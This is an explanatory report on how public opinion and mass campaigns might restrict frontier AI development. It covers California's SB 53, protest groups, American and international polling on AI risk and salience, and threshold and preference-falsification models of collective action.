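# Public opinion, mass campaigns and the restriction of frontier AI

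## The question, the actors and the terms

Frontier AI is the usual name for the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence models at any given time. These models can write, program, carry out long tasks and take on new kinds of work without being rebuilt. A small number of companies train them. Polls in many countries find widespread unease about the technology, and since 2023 a growing number of organisations have tried to turn that unease into rules, a slowdown or a halt. Whether they can succeed depends partly on how AI works, but mostly on how the political process turns a widely shared opinion into limits that bind unwilling companies.

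### Frontier AI and its developers

Each generation of AI models overtakes the last, so lawmakers who want to regulate frontier models need a fixed test. California adopted one in September 2025 in the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). The law firm Orrick explains in *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) that the Act defines a frontier model as one trained on a broad set of data using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. Later training of the same model counts towards the total. A computer performing a billion billion operations a second would take about three years to reach that threshold, but developers do it in months by linking tens of thousands of chips. The threshold is only a proxy for a model's abilities, because it measures the computing used in training,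 and a clever enough developer might get the same abilities with less.

A frontier AI developer is one of the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Protesters have gathered outside the offices of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which have competitors in the United States and China. Universities and public laboratories play little part. According to Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), companies make over 90% of notable AI models, and the computing power behind such models has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Almost all of that computing power depends on a single chip foundry in Taiwan. This concentration means that anyone who wants to limit the technology has only a few companies to influence, but each is rich and has a close rival.

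These companies are private in that no state owns them, though outsiders can buy shares. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, in the largest stock offering on record. AP's *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026) noted that investors went ahead despite public anxiety about lives and livelihoods. A stock listing does not give citizens a say over what a company trains.

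Executives make that decision with investors' money. No voter or minister makes it directly, and SB 53 does not change that. The law firm Mayer Brown's summary, *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers* (2025), lists four duties: to publish a safety framework, to post a report before giving outsiders access to a new frontier model, to send assessments of catastrophic risk to the state's emergency office, and to report critical safety incidents. A developer that does all four can start its next training run without anyone's permission. Public campaigning on frontier AI began with an objection to leaving such decisions to executives. The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), which started it, states that "Such decisions must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders". In October 2026, protesters outside OpenAI's San Francisco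 office still had signs that read "We Didn't Elect Big Tech", according to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026).

### Five levels of constraint

People say that pressure has "constrained" a company both when its chief executive gives a worried interview and when a building project stops. This report uses five levels to distinguish such outcomes.

1. Attention. Politicians, journalists or executives take up the subject, and nobody has committed to anything.
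2. A promise. A company or government states publicly what it will do or refrain from doing, and nobody can compel it to keep its word.
3. A law. A legislature or regulator lays down a binding rule, which may demand a great deal or only paperwork.
4. An enforced limit. A developer wants to do some particular thing, such as train a model or put up a data centre, and cannot, or pays a real penalty for doing it.
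5. Measurably slower development. New capabilities arrive later than they would have without the pressure, across the whole field and not just at one firm.

The 2023 letter shows that a campaign can attract attention without securing the restriction it seeks. Its signatories asked for a public and verifiable pause of at least six months on training anything more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. If developers did not pause, they wanted governments to impose a moratorium, a temporary halt to an activity. Developers went on to train far more powerful systems.

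The levels need not come in order. A county board that refuses a building permit goes straight to an enforced limit without any law on AI, and a company could in principle keep a promise so well that no law was needed. Gains can also be reversed or delayed. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 created a transparency regime for AI developers, and President Trump rescinded it. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 contained testing and transparency requirements that safety advocates had championed, and the EU has since postponed part of the Act. *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, cites both as evidence that such successes are fragile.

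Slower development is the hardest level to establish, because it requires a comparison with what would have happened otherwise, which nobody can observe. Counterfactual influence is how much more likely a campaign made an outcome. A campaign has no such influence on a law that would have passed anyway. Displacement is the movement of a restricted activity to another place, company or method. If one developer pauses and a competitor trains an equivalent model a month later, campaigners have achieved an enforced limit, or at least a kept promise, but have delayed development by only a month.

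### Three routes from opinion to constraint

The route through law is the longest, because voters' opinions have to worry candidates, the winners have to write a rule, and officials have to enforce it against a company with good lawyers. Guardrails Action, an American campaign group, began pressing candidates in October 2026. Gold (2026), in *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates*, reported the group's warning that politicians who did not commit to safety regulation would face "active, mobilized opposition". On the other side, Leading the Future, a network of political spending committees whose backers include OpenAI's Greg Brockman, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour the industry's agenda and oppose those who do not, according to Transformer.

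Campaigners can also put pressure on companies directly. Customers can cancel subscriptions, employees can resign, investors can lose confidence and protesters can sit outside the offices. A company weighs its concession cost, which is what it loses by giving campaigners what they ask, against its disruption cost, which is what it loses if the campaign continues. For a developer that stops training alone, the concession cost is enormous, since its competitors would take its customers and probably its staff. The group Stop the AI Race designed its demand around this difficulty. It wants the chief executive of every major lab to commit publicly to pausing frontier development if every other major lab in the world credibly does the same. The novelist Sloan (2026), in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, admired the demand's elegance and would not have joined a march against AI in general.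 The conditional pledge is attractive because an executive gives up little by making it. But it stops no development until every competitor has made it too and someone has defined "credibly".

The public can also restrict frontier AI by opposing the infrastructure it depends on. Developers train and run their models in data centres, warehouses of computers that need land, electricity and often water. Building them requires the consent of local officials, who may never have considered frontier AI. Neighbours who object to noise or to their electricity bills can block a data centre without holding any view on AI. A refusal takes effect at once, but it applies only to that site, not to any particular model.

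### Direction, salience and two kinds of advocacy

Polls mostly record the direction of opinion, or which side people take. Salience is how much an issue matters to them when they vote, buy or act. In an Ada Lovelace Institute survey of the British public, 72% of respondents said that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI. That result shows the direction of their opinion but doesn't measure how many would change their vote over it.

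Politicians consider how much voters care about an issue as well as how many support each side. Suppose that 700 of a district's 1,000 voters want a limit on AI and the other 300 do not. Five of the 700 would switch their vote over the issue, compared with 20 of the 300, some of whom work in the industry. A legislator who sides with the majority therefore gains five votes and loses 20. A campaign in that district would achieve far more by making a few dozen existing supporters care more than by persuading a 701st person. A trigger event (an accident, disclosure or disaster that suddenly makes a risk vivid) can have the same effect overnight, but campaigners can't control when it happens.

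A mass campaign is an organised effort to win a demand by getting many members of the public to act or speak. Inside advocacy means persuading officials or company staff directly, without mobilising the public. People worried about AI have mostly chosen inside advocacy, taking jobs in the labs' safety teams, government and think tanks. In a 2025 report quoted by Transformer, Social Change Lab, a group that studies protest, described this work as "expert-driven, slow-moving, and disconnected from broader public energy".

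SB 53 is a fair example of what inside advocacy can win. Encode Justice, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action sponsored the bill. A California State Assembly committee analysis lists Anthropic and a coalition of civil society, labour and AI safety groups among its supporters. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it, and several other trade associations said they would oppose it unless it was amended. The bill became law, but it is milder than SB 1047, an earlier bill that failed, according to Mondaq's *California Enacts SB 53 Setting New Standards for Frontier AI Safety Disclosures*. A law that a frontier developer supports is unlikely to stop that developer from doing something it badly wants to do.

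### Campaigning from 2023 to 2026

The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published its pause letter on 22 March 2023, and 31,810 people have signed it. Around the same time Joep Meindertsma, an engineer in Utrecht, brought together the online group that became PauseAI, a grassroots movement with chapters in 15 countries, according to the magazine Shaastra. Hollywood's writers struck for 148 days that year, partly over AI. *AI resistance* (2025), a survey from the Berlin research institute HIIG, includes the strike among many acts of refusal by artists, workers and environmentalists. On 1 September 2025 Guido Reichstadter set up a folding chair outside Anthropic's headquarters and began a hunger strike, as Morgan (2026) describes in *Inside the AI resistance*. Michael Trazzi fasted for a week outside Google DeepMind's offices in London. That autumn the Future of Life Institute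 issued a second appeal, for a ban on superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) until there is strong public support for building it and broad scientific consensus that it can be safe. In early 2026 protesters held a march in London that The Contentious Politics of AI Network's *Monthly contestation updates* (2026) called the biggest anti-AI protest ever. Around then a movement named Humans First also launched, and QuitGPT, a consumer boycott, gained attention. Stop the AI Race marched from OpenAI to Anthropic in July. In August climate activists, civil rights leaders and trade unionists launched Irreplaceable, which seeks federal legislation. In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in protest, and the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI gave public warnings. Irreplaceable's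 *National Walkout to Freeze AI* quoted Sanders, Coxon and both chief executives to recruit for 20 October, when activists rallied across 50 American cities and campuses. At the end of November another group opened a campaign for a freeze, modelled on the movement against nuclear weapons of the late 1970s and 1980s.

Campaigns to restrict frontier AI have gathered many signatures but drawn few protesters. The superintelligence statement has 134,015 signatures, more than four times as many as the pause letter. But signing takes a minute, and it shows which side people are on more than how much the issue matters to them. About two dozen people turned up at OpenAI's office for the October walkout, by KQED's estimate. Holly Elmore, who directs PauseAI's American branch, has said its protests are small because people who truly understand the issue "tend to not like protesting".

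### Three expectations of public pressure

Some campaigners think public demand is what efforts to restrict frontier AI have been missing. Lovely (2026), in *Freeze AI!*, cites the nuclear freeze as a precedent. In 1980 the defence analyst Randall Forsberg proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons together, and a little over two years later an estimated one million people marched to Central Park in support. Lovely argues that the demand drew such numbers because anyone could understand it and it applied to both sides. Irreplaceable's *Our Plan* sets a timetable for a similar campaign: build a base in 2026, build a coalition in 2027, force every candidate to answer in the 2028 election, and have binding federal rules in place by 1 January 2030. The case for trying is partly that inside advocates have kept little of what they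 won, and partly that they cannot match the industry's spending. The weak point is speed. Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI in Britain, draws hope from the campaign against the slave trade, which beat a deeply rooted economic interest. But that campaign took 20 years to win its first great act of Parliament, and many people who fear frontier AI do not think they have that long.

Others expect public opinion to win attention and promises but nothing more, for two independent reasons. The first is that the opinion is shallow, since people dislike many things that they never vote on, and they go on using the products. The second is that competition is too strong, because every developer and every government fears what its rivals would do with a lead. Some go further and hold that useful technologies always spread. Rothman (2026), in *Why AI Doomers Look to the Nuclear Freeze Movement*, doubts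 the original freeze as a precedent and repeats the columnist Charles Krauthammer's verdict on it, "an idea of unmatched strategic vacuity". Defenders of public pressure reply to the first reason that salience can change quickly, and that opinion may not need to run very deep because it is better at blocking things than at building them. They answer the competition argument by demanding that both sides stop, as Forsberg did in the original freeze campaign and Stop the AI Race does now, though this answer holds only if each side can check that the other has stopped.

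Anton Leicht, a researcher and writer, predicted in a September 2025 essay quoted by Transformer that a popular AI safety movement would be "captured by reductive overtones" and would muddy the policy debate with unworkable proposals. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who moved to AI safety, expects much the same from an alliance with broader anti-AI groups, and says the two camps cannot even agree on the facts about data centres' water use. Such pressure could produce laws and enforced limits that leave frontier training alone, because legislators would deal with whatever made people angriest. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, however, thinks that many technical and policy people underestimate what the public can understand. Fight for the Future, a digital rights group that has run prominent campaigns against AI in surveillance and warfare, combined the two camps' concerns in *don't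 trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026), which calls for regulation that addresses harm already done and also prevents future harm. But one group's press statement is weak evidence of how a mass movement would behave. Irreplaceable plans to recruit on electricity bills, layoffs and AI's effects on children, and then to ask Congress for a hard line against catastrophic risk as well, but if Leicht is right, its negotiators will trade that last demand away.

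## What the public thinks about AI and how much it cares

Most Americans think AI is developing too fast, but very few count it among the issues that matter most to them.

### American opinion in 2026

AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, interviewed 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly, with a sampling error of ±2.9 points. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that another 27% thought the pace was about right. Majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) chose "too fast".

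Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found that 38% of Americans were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. But when Quinnipiac asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. A campaign to halt training because AI might escape human control therefore appeals to the greater of these two worries for about a third of the public.

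Single polls can mislead, so *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five US surveys, all with random samples. Roser left out opt-in panels, which anyone can join, because they can go badly wrong. In one opt-in poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew Research Center put the same question to a randomly recruited panel, 3% agreed.

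In all five surveys, more people were negative about AI than positive. Pew asked 3,488 adults in June whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned or more excited. It found that 52% were more concerned, 9% were more excited, and 37% felt both equally. Ipsos asked 2,545 adults in October, for ABC News and The Washington Post, how good or bad AI was for society. Only 2% answered "extremely good", while 17% answered "extremely bad". That 17% is probably a better guide than the larger figures to how many people a campaign could recruit.

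### How wording changes the numbers

Offering a middle answer changes the result considerably. In May, Gallup and Bentley University let people answer that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, and 52% did, while 39% said more harm and 9% said more good. In March, Quinnipiac asked 1,397 adults by telephone about AI's effect on their day-to-day lives, without offering a middle answer, and 55% said more harm and 34% said more good. The positive share was 25 points higher than in the Gallup poll, and the negative share was 16 points higher. The comparison is rough because the two questions differ in other ways, but it suggests that a large part of the public has no firm view and that many of these people lean towards the positive answer when they have no middle option.

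The option to say "not sure" has a similar effect. In February, 63% of Americans said AI was advancing too quickly, 19% said the pace was about right, 2% said too slowly and 16% were not sure, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). In an Economist poll by YouGov (2026) in May, 71% said too fast, 27% about right and 2% too slow, which left nobody undecided. Among the people in Pew's sample who gave an opinion, 75% said too quickly, so the eight-point gap between the headline figures does not show that alarm grew over those three months.

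Questions about human extinction vary the most. Quinnipiac asked only whether AI "could potentially threaten" survival, and a cautious person can be somewhat concerned about a remote possibility. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports concern about AI causing the end of humanity. In a separate survey, YouGov asked about "a technology" without naming AI. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) describes a survey in which the magazine The Argument asked 3,008 registered voters how likely extinction was.

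| What people answered about | Pollster or source | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival | Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
| AI causing the end of humanity | YouGov, 2026 | 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives concerned |
| A technology causing the end of the human race | YouGov | 41% very or somewhat concerned |
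| Humanity going extinct because of AI | Jain, May–June 2026 | 27% think it likely |

The 73% that campaigners quote is a sound measure of how many people feel some worry, but only about a quarter of voters expect the worst to happen.

### Polls that campaigners commission

The Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 pause letter, chose the questions for its own survey of American adults on advanced AI. Just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause on development until safety is proven (Future of Life Institute, 2025). In September 2026, Quinnipiac, which has no stake in the matter, gave people four options, and 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, while 47% chose to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that month that Americans want to slow development but not stop it. The questions differ, and the first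 survey came about a year before the others, but it looks as if roughly half of those who accept a pause when it is the only option offered would prefer a slowdown. Groups that demand a freeze therefore start with firm support from under a third of the public, while groups that demand slower development could start with about three-quarters.

A leading question doesn't always produce a higher number. The advocacy group Demand Progress commissioned an online poll of 2,000 adults in September 2025. The question, given in full in *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025), was whether AI could be used in dangerous ways in the next few years, with weapons of mass destruction and blackmail as examples. Even with that prompting, 63% said yes, ten points below the share who told Quinnipiac a year later that they were concerned about human survival.

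The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for safety rules, asked people whether they agreed or disagreed with statements. Survey researchers distrust this format because people who have never considered a subject tend to agree with whatever they hear. The institute's *The AI Safety Majority*, a poll of 1,007 likely voters, found that 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems and 82% agreed that companies should not build smarter-than-human AI until they can show that it can be controlled. Neutral pollsters found similarly high support for safeguards that require no sacrifice from the public. About eight in ten adults told AP-NORC that keeping AI under human control should be an extremely or very important government priority, and 86% told Quinnipiac that companies should have to meet independent safety standards.

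The sponsor's influence is easier to see in what the AI Policy Institute chose to emphasise. It calls partisan differences negligible, which is true of support for the off switch (88% of Democrats, 83% of Republicans), but the parties differ widely on how dangerous AI is. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on a September poll, 53% of Democrats call the risks very serious, compared with 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans. Republicans are nearly as likely as Democrats to want the safeguards but see less need for them, so their support may weaken sooner when a party leader opposes a particular bill.

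### China, growth and jobs

The usual argument against restricting AI is that the country would lose something, most often its lead over China. President Trump opposes a slowdown for this reason. When pollsters have put versions of this argument to the public, majorities have still favored caution. In December 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reported a Fox News poll in which eight in ten registered voters preferred careful development to manage the risks and two in ten preferred rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. The 86% who supported safety standards in Quinnipiac's survey were answering a question that included the words "even if it slows down AI development". In the same survey, 81% put safety above staying at the forefront of innovation and 14% put innovation first, according to International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans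 Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026).

These trade-offs are mild, however. "Careful" is an attractive word, and none of the three questions specifies what people would have to give up. Respondents might answer differently if they had to accept that China would train the stronger system first, or that their pension fund would lose a tenth of its value. Opponents of a real bill would tell voters about such consequences. The figures of 80% and more are best read as an upper limit on support, measured before any opposing campaign.

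Importance ratings are even weaker evidence, because people can rate everything as important. Ortutay and Sanders report that most adults want the government to give high priority to both economic growth and human control of AI. But the ratings do show which goals have broader support. About eight in ten adults said protecting workers should be a high priority, compared with about half for promoting innovation and slightly fewer for competing with China, the president's main argument.

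Restrictions on an industry generally threaten jobs, which gives its defenders an argument against them. But many people expect AI itself to destroy jobs, so concern about employment helps those who want restrictions. Seven in ten Americans thought that AI would cut jobs, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's March release, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Far fewer feel personally at risk. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) found that 27% of workers worried that technology could make their own job obsolete, up seven points from a year earlier. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) found that concern is also growing among the young. People who fear for their own livelihood are more likely to vote on the issue than people who fear for the labour market in general, so the 27% may matter more to politicians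 than the 70%. But a worried truck driver might be satisfied by retraining money or a ban on driverless trucks, neither of which would limit a frontier developer.

### How much people care

In The Argument's poll of registered voters, taken between 29 May and 3 June 2026, 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of all the voters polled thought extinction likely and still left AI out of their top two.

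By subtraction, about 2% of voters both expected extinction and ranked AI that high. That is roughly 7% of those who expected extinction, compared with about 5% of everyone else. The figures are small enough for rounding to matter, but on this evidence people who believe AI will probably kill everyone are hardly more likely than others to treat it as a leading political issue.

Jain's title overstates the case by saying that these voters "don't care". This measure leaves out a person who ranks AI third, after prices and health care. Some voters may expect extinction only in the distant future, or doubt that any politician could prevent it. Others may have agreed with an alarming statement without giving it much thought. Each explanation would call for a different campaign, but a legislator who reads the poll sees the same 6% whichever is true.

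Applying these shares to an electorate of 1,000 shows how a large majority can produce very few votes. About 640 people think AI is developing too fast. If 6% of them put AI in their top two issues, as voters in general do, that leaves 38. To reward a party for its position on AI, these 38 must also see a difference between the parties, and most Americans don't. In AP-NORC's September poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI and 21% the Republicans, while 39% said neither party could be trusted to do a good job. At those rates, 17 of the 38 have a preference, nine for the Democrats and eight for the Republicans. The Democrats' net gain is one vote, and most of the 17 probably already supported the party they prefer on AI.

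The calculation assumes that people who care about AI resemble everyone else, which can't be quite right, and it mixes a poll of adults with a poll of registered voters. Even so, it shows that campaigners face two separate obstacles. Few people rank the issue highly, and those who do have no obvious party to vote for. A candidate could remove the second obstacle without changing anyone's mind about AI. If the 38 had been evenly divided between two candidates and all of them moved to the one who promised strict limits, the margin would shift by 38 votes in 1,000, or nearly four percentage points, which is enough to decide a close race.

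### Before and after September 2026

The Argument's poll predates Coxon's resignation and the chief executives' warnings in September, which were as likely as any events to change opinion. The best test of whether they did is a question that Quinnipiac asked both before and after them. In March, 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives and 34% expected more good than harm. At the end of September, the figures were 53% and 34%, a difference well within sampling error.

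YouGov, however, said in its September headline that concerns were "rising quickly". Both pollsters could be right. The September warnings were about rogue AI agents, and Quinnipiac's repeated question, which is about day-to-day life, may have missed a change in people's fear of losing control. YouGov also recruits from an opt-in panel, though it adjusts its samples to match the population. On the evidence so far, a month of extraordinary publicity made little difference to which side Americans take. To find out whether it made them care more about the issue, repeating the question behind The Argument's 6% would be more useful than another poll on which side they take.

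Opinion has moved more over several years. When Pew first asked its question in 2021, concerned respondents outnumbered excited ones by about two to one. By 2026 the ratio was more than five to one, though Pew had slightly changed the wording, from "artificial intelligence computer programs" to "artificial intelligence (AI)", and ChatGPT had changed what most people understand by the term. The rise has not been steady. In the Bentley survey by Gallup (2026), the share who said AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39%. On YouGov's question about the end of humanity, a partisan split opened between 2023 and 2026, as concern rose from 42% to 61% among liberals but barely changed among conservatives (45% to 44%).

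The Seismic Foundation, a non-profit concerned with public awareness of AI, reports that concern about loss of control fell from 67% to 36%. Answers to the questions that Gallup and YouGov have repeated did not shift by anything close to 31 points. Wording alone can produce a gap of this size, as results from Quinnipiac's question on AI and YouGov's question on "a technology" differ by 32 points. Unless the foundation put the same question to the same kind of sample both times, the fall is weak evidence that concern has collapsed. Our World in Data points out that comparable long-run data on AI opinion is rare, so any dramatic trend is hard to check.

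### Opinion outside the United States

Americans are unusually worried about AI. Gallup polled 37 countries, and in 34 of them more adults expressed positive feelings about AI than negative ones (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). These feelings are a poor guide to the policies people want, since a person can enjoy a technology and still want it regulated. But the result is awkward for any campaign that needs several governments to act together. American organisers can point to a worried majority at home, but they can't assume that voters elsewhere are pressing their own governments in the same direction.

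Wealth seems to be related to fear about AI. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) reports that people in rich countries with many daily AI users tended to fear more for the future, a pattern Gallup named the "Paradox of the Worried West".

### The objection from daily use

Gault's title contains a common objection to all these polls, which is that people's actions show what they really want, and people are using AI. In NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026), daily personal use in the United States rose from 14% of adults in April 2025 to 21% in November, while the share who had never used AI fell from 51% to 38%. By 2026, roughly one American in four used a chatbot every day, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026).

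Some evidence supports the objection. YouGov (2026) found in March that 47% of Americans expected AI's effects on society to be entirely or mostly negative. Among those who had seen others use AI but never tried it, the figure was 62%. People who use AI must therefore be less negative than average, and opinion might soften as more people join them, but it hasn't so far. Use grew quickly between 2025 and 2026, yet the share of people in Gallup's survey who saw more harm than good in AI rose by eight points.

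Daily use of AI doesn't show whether people want more powerful systems. A student who pays for a chatbot to help with her essays shows that the help is worth more to her than the subscription price, but not whether she wants the developer to train a system ten times more powerful next year, because nobody offered her that choice. Giving up the chatbot would put her at a disadvantage to her classmates and would not delay the next system. For many people, use isn't voluntary in the ordinary sense. NORC found that daily use at work rose from 15% to 23% during 2025, and employers presumably contributed to the increase. Someone can use a product and vote to limit its maker without contradiction, just as a driver can vote for stricter exhaust standards.

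The objection is stronger as a prediction of how people would behave under pressure. People who rely on AI every day may desert a campaign whose demands would make their tools slower, more expensive or unavailable. A halt to the training of new frontier models would leave the existing ones running, so campaigners can truthfully tell users that they would keep what they have. A boycott, by contrast, asks users to give up tools they rely on.

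## Why people hide opinions that many others share

A poll can find a majority whose members don't know they are in one. A woman who tells a pollster that AI is developing too fast may never mention it at work, and may assume that her colleagues would disagree. If her colleagues share her view and also keep quiet, nobody in the office will seem worried. This can happen because people lie about their views, misjudge what others think, or stay silent. Social scientists have a separate name for each of these, and each calls for a different remedy.

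### Three ways a common view can seem rare

Preference falsification occurs when social pressure leads people to state views in public that differ from the ones they hold in private. The economist Timur Kuran developed the idea. In *Preference Falsification*, Sunstein (2025) gives the example of a senator who voted against a nominee he knew. When she asked why, he replied that "more people supported you than voted for you". Where falsification is common, people give different answers in a secret ballot and at a public meeting. Publicly stated opinion can also shift quickly when the penalties for speaking change, even if nobody changes their mind.

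Pluralistic ignorance is a shared mistake about what others think that makes a common view seem rare. Miller (2023), in *A century of pluralistic ignorance*, credits the social psychologist Floyd Allport with the concept, and Allport and his student Daniel Katz published the term in 1931. For example, students who can't follow a lecture often keep quiet, and each takes the others' silence for understanding, even though no one has lied. If pluralistic ignorance is why people hide a common opinion, their guesses about each other will err in the same direction, and accurate figures on what others think should correct them.

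The German pollster Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann described the spiral of silence in 1974. People fear isolation, so they watch which opinions seem to be gaining and go quiet when their own seems to be losing. Their silence makes their side look smaller, which silences more of them. The theory predicts that this silence grows over time, and that a loud minority can look like a majority. *The cultural evolution of pluralistic ignorance* (Gavrilets, Karl and Gelfand, 2026) gives the example of Republicans who support childhood vaccines. They are a majority of their party, but they take less part in online discussions that the anti-vaccine minority dominates.

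Someone who hides a view leaves others with less evidence of how common it is. People who share the view then underestimate its support, expect more disapproval than they would really meet, and have a stronger reason to hide it themselves. Campaigners who say that officials and executives privately fear AI, or who expect a resignation like Jacob Coxon's to bring others forward, are assuming that something like this is happening.

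### How one person can decide whether everyone speaks

Suppose ten employees are discussing a product launch that each privately thinks the company should delay. They differ only in how many others must object before they object too. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) calls this number a person's threshold. It is lower for people with secure jobs or strong feelings and higher for people with a lot to lose.

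If each person in a group of ten objects only after a certain number of others have, and these thresholds run from 0 to 9, everyone ends up objecting. The person with threshold 0 objects first, which prompts the person with threshold 1, and so on until all ten have spoken. But if the threshold of 1 is raised to 2, only the first person objects. The other nine stay silent because each needs to see at least two objectors and sees only one.

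If r people have spoken, F(r) people will have spoken after the next round, where F(r) is the number of people whose threshold is r or lower. In the original meeting, F(0) = 1, F(1) = 2 and so on up to F(9) = 10. After the change, F(0) = 1 and F(1) = 1, so the process stops after one person speaks. The average threshold has risen only from 4.5 to 4.6, and all ten people still want the delay. A manager who judged by what she heard would think that all ten wanted it in the first case and only one did in the second.

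Granovetter used the example of 100 people in a square who might riot to show that the spread of thresholds can matter more than their average. If the thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25, about six people riot when the standard deviation (a measure of spread) is just under 12.2, and nearly everyone does when it is just over 12.2. Chance also matters, so two cities with identical populations could have very different histories. Granovetter imagined random crowds of 100 drawn from a city where thresholds are spread evenly from 0% to 99%. In 37% of these crowds nobody has a threshold of zero, so no riot starts. In another 14% one person riots and nobody joins in.

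Personal ties can also change the result. Suppose a man will join once half of a crowd of 100 has joined, and 48 have so far. If he knows 20 of them, 15 of whom have joined, and gives friends twice the weight of strangers, he in effect sees 63 out of 120, or 52.5%, and joins.

Granovetter assumed that people follow their thresholds exactly, and he did not test the model on real crowds. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, dropped that assumption in simulations that gave each person a small chance, about 3% on average, of acting too early or holding back too long. When thresholds were exact and followed Granovetter's critical bell curve, only a quarter of their 100-person groups reached nearly full participation. With a little randomness, all of them did within 25 rounds. In a large group, somebody is likely to act early, which can prompt others who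 would otherwise have kept waiting. Groups of ten stayed almost as unpredictable as before. This suggests that silence is less stable in a large public that strongly wants something than in a cabinet or a company board, where the lack of one person willing to speak may be enough to preserve it. But the simulations don't show how long the change would take, because a round has no fixed length in real time.

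### Why revolutions surprise the people in them

Granovetter took thresholds as given, and Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, explained where they might come from. In his model, a person choosing which side to support in public weighs reputation against integrity, and ignores his own effect on the outcome because one voice is too small to matter. The reputational reward for joining a side grows with the side's size. The loss of integrity grows with the gap between what the person says in public and what he believes. Those who most dislike the government therefore switch first, and its strongest supporters hold out longest.

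Kuran's diagrams include two societies where support for the government looks unanimous because nobody openly opposes it. In the first, a bandwagon would start only if people expected the opposition to have more than 50% support, and the opposition would then settle at 80%. In the second, an expectation above 20% would be enough, and everyone would end up supporting the opposition. Kuran measured "revolutionary potential" by subtracting the required jump in expectations from the resulting shift in the opposition's support, which gives 0.3 for the first society and 0.8 for the second.

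Growing discontent raises this potential but does not trigger action on its own. People's expectations of each other, or what they stand to lose, must also change. Kuran cites research by Snyder and Tilly that found no correlation between mass discontent and collective violence in France from 1830 to 1960. Polls on AI show the same gap between disliking something and acting on it, though this can happen when people give an issue low priority, even if they aren't afraid to speak.

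There is good historical evidence that revolutions surprise even revolutionaries. In September 1977 the CIA judged in a study that the Shah of Iran's position was very secure, and he fled 16 months later. In the spring of 1978 Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution, was still telling close associates that the Shah would survive. Early in 1917 Lenin told listeners in Switzerland that his generation would die before the revolution came. Within weeks, people queuing for food, 20,000 locked-out workers, off-duty soldiers and Women's Day marchers had filled the streets of Petrograd, and the Tsar fell four days later.

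Kuran's account does not always correctly predict who acts first. Michaeli and Spiro (2017) write in *The dynamics of revolutions* that existing theories always predict that the most extreme opponents will begin a revolution. That fits Iran, but moderates began the Egyptian uprising of the Arab Spring and many of the revolutions against communism in Eastern Europe. A campaign that waits for its most committed members to start a wave may therefore overlook moderates who could start one.

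### How badly people misjudge each other

The best evidence of pluralistic ignorance comes from surveys on climate change. Andre and colleagues (2024) used the Gallup World Poll to ask people in 125 countries whether they would give 1% of their household income every month to fight global warming, and how many of 100 other people in their country would. Overall, 69% said they would. *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change* (Geiger, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) analysed 55 of the countries and found that people underestimated their compatriots' willingness by an average of 28 percentage points. The gap ranged from 11 points in the United Kingdom to 43 in Bosnia and Herzegovina. Sparkman, Geiger and Weber (2022) surveyed 6,119 Americans and found that 66% to 80% supported major climate policies, while the average guess of that support was between 37% and 43%.

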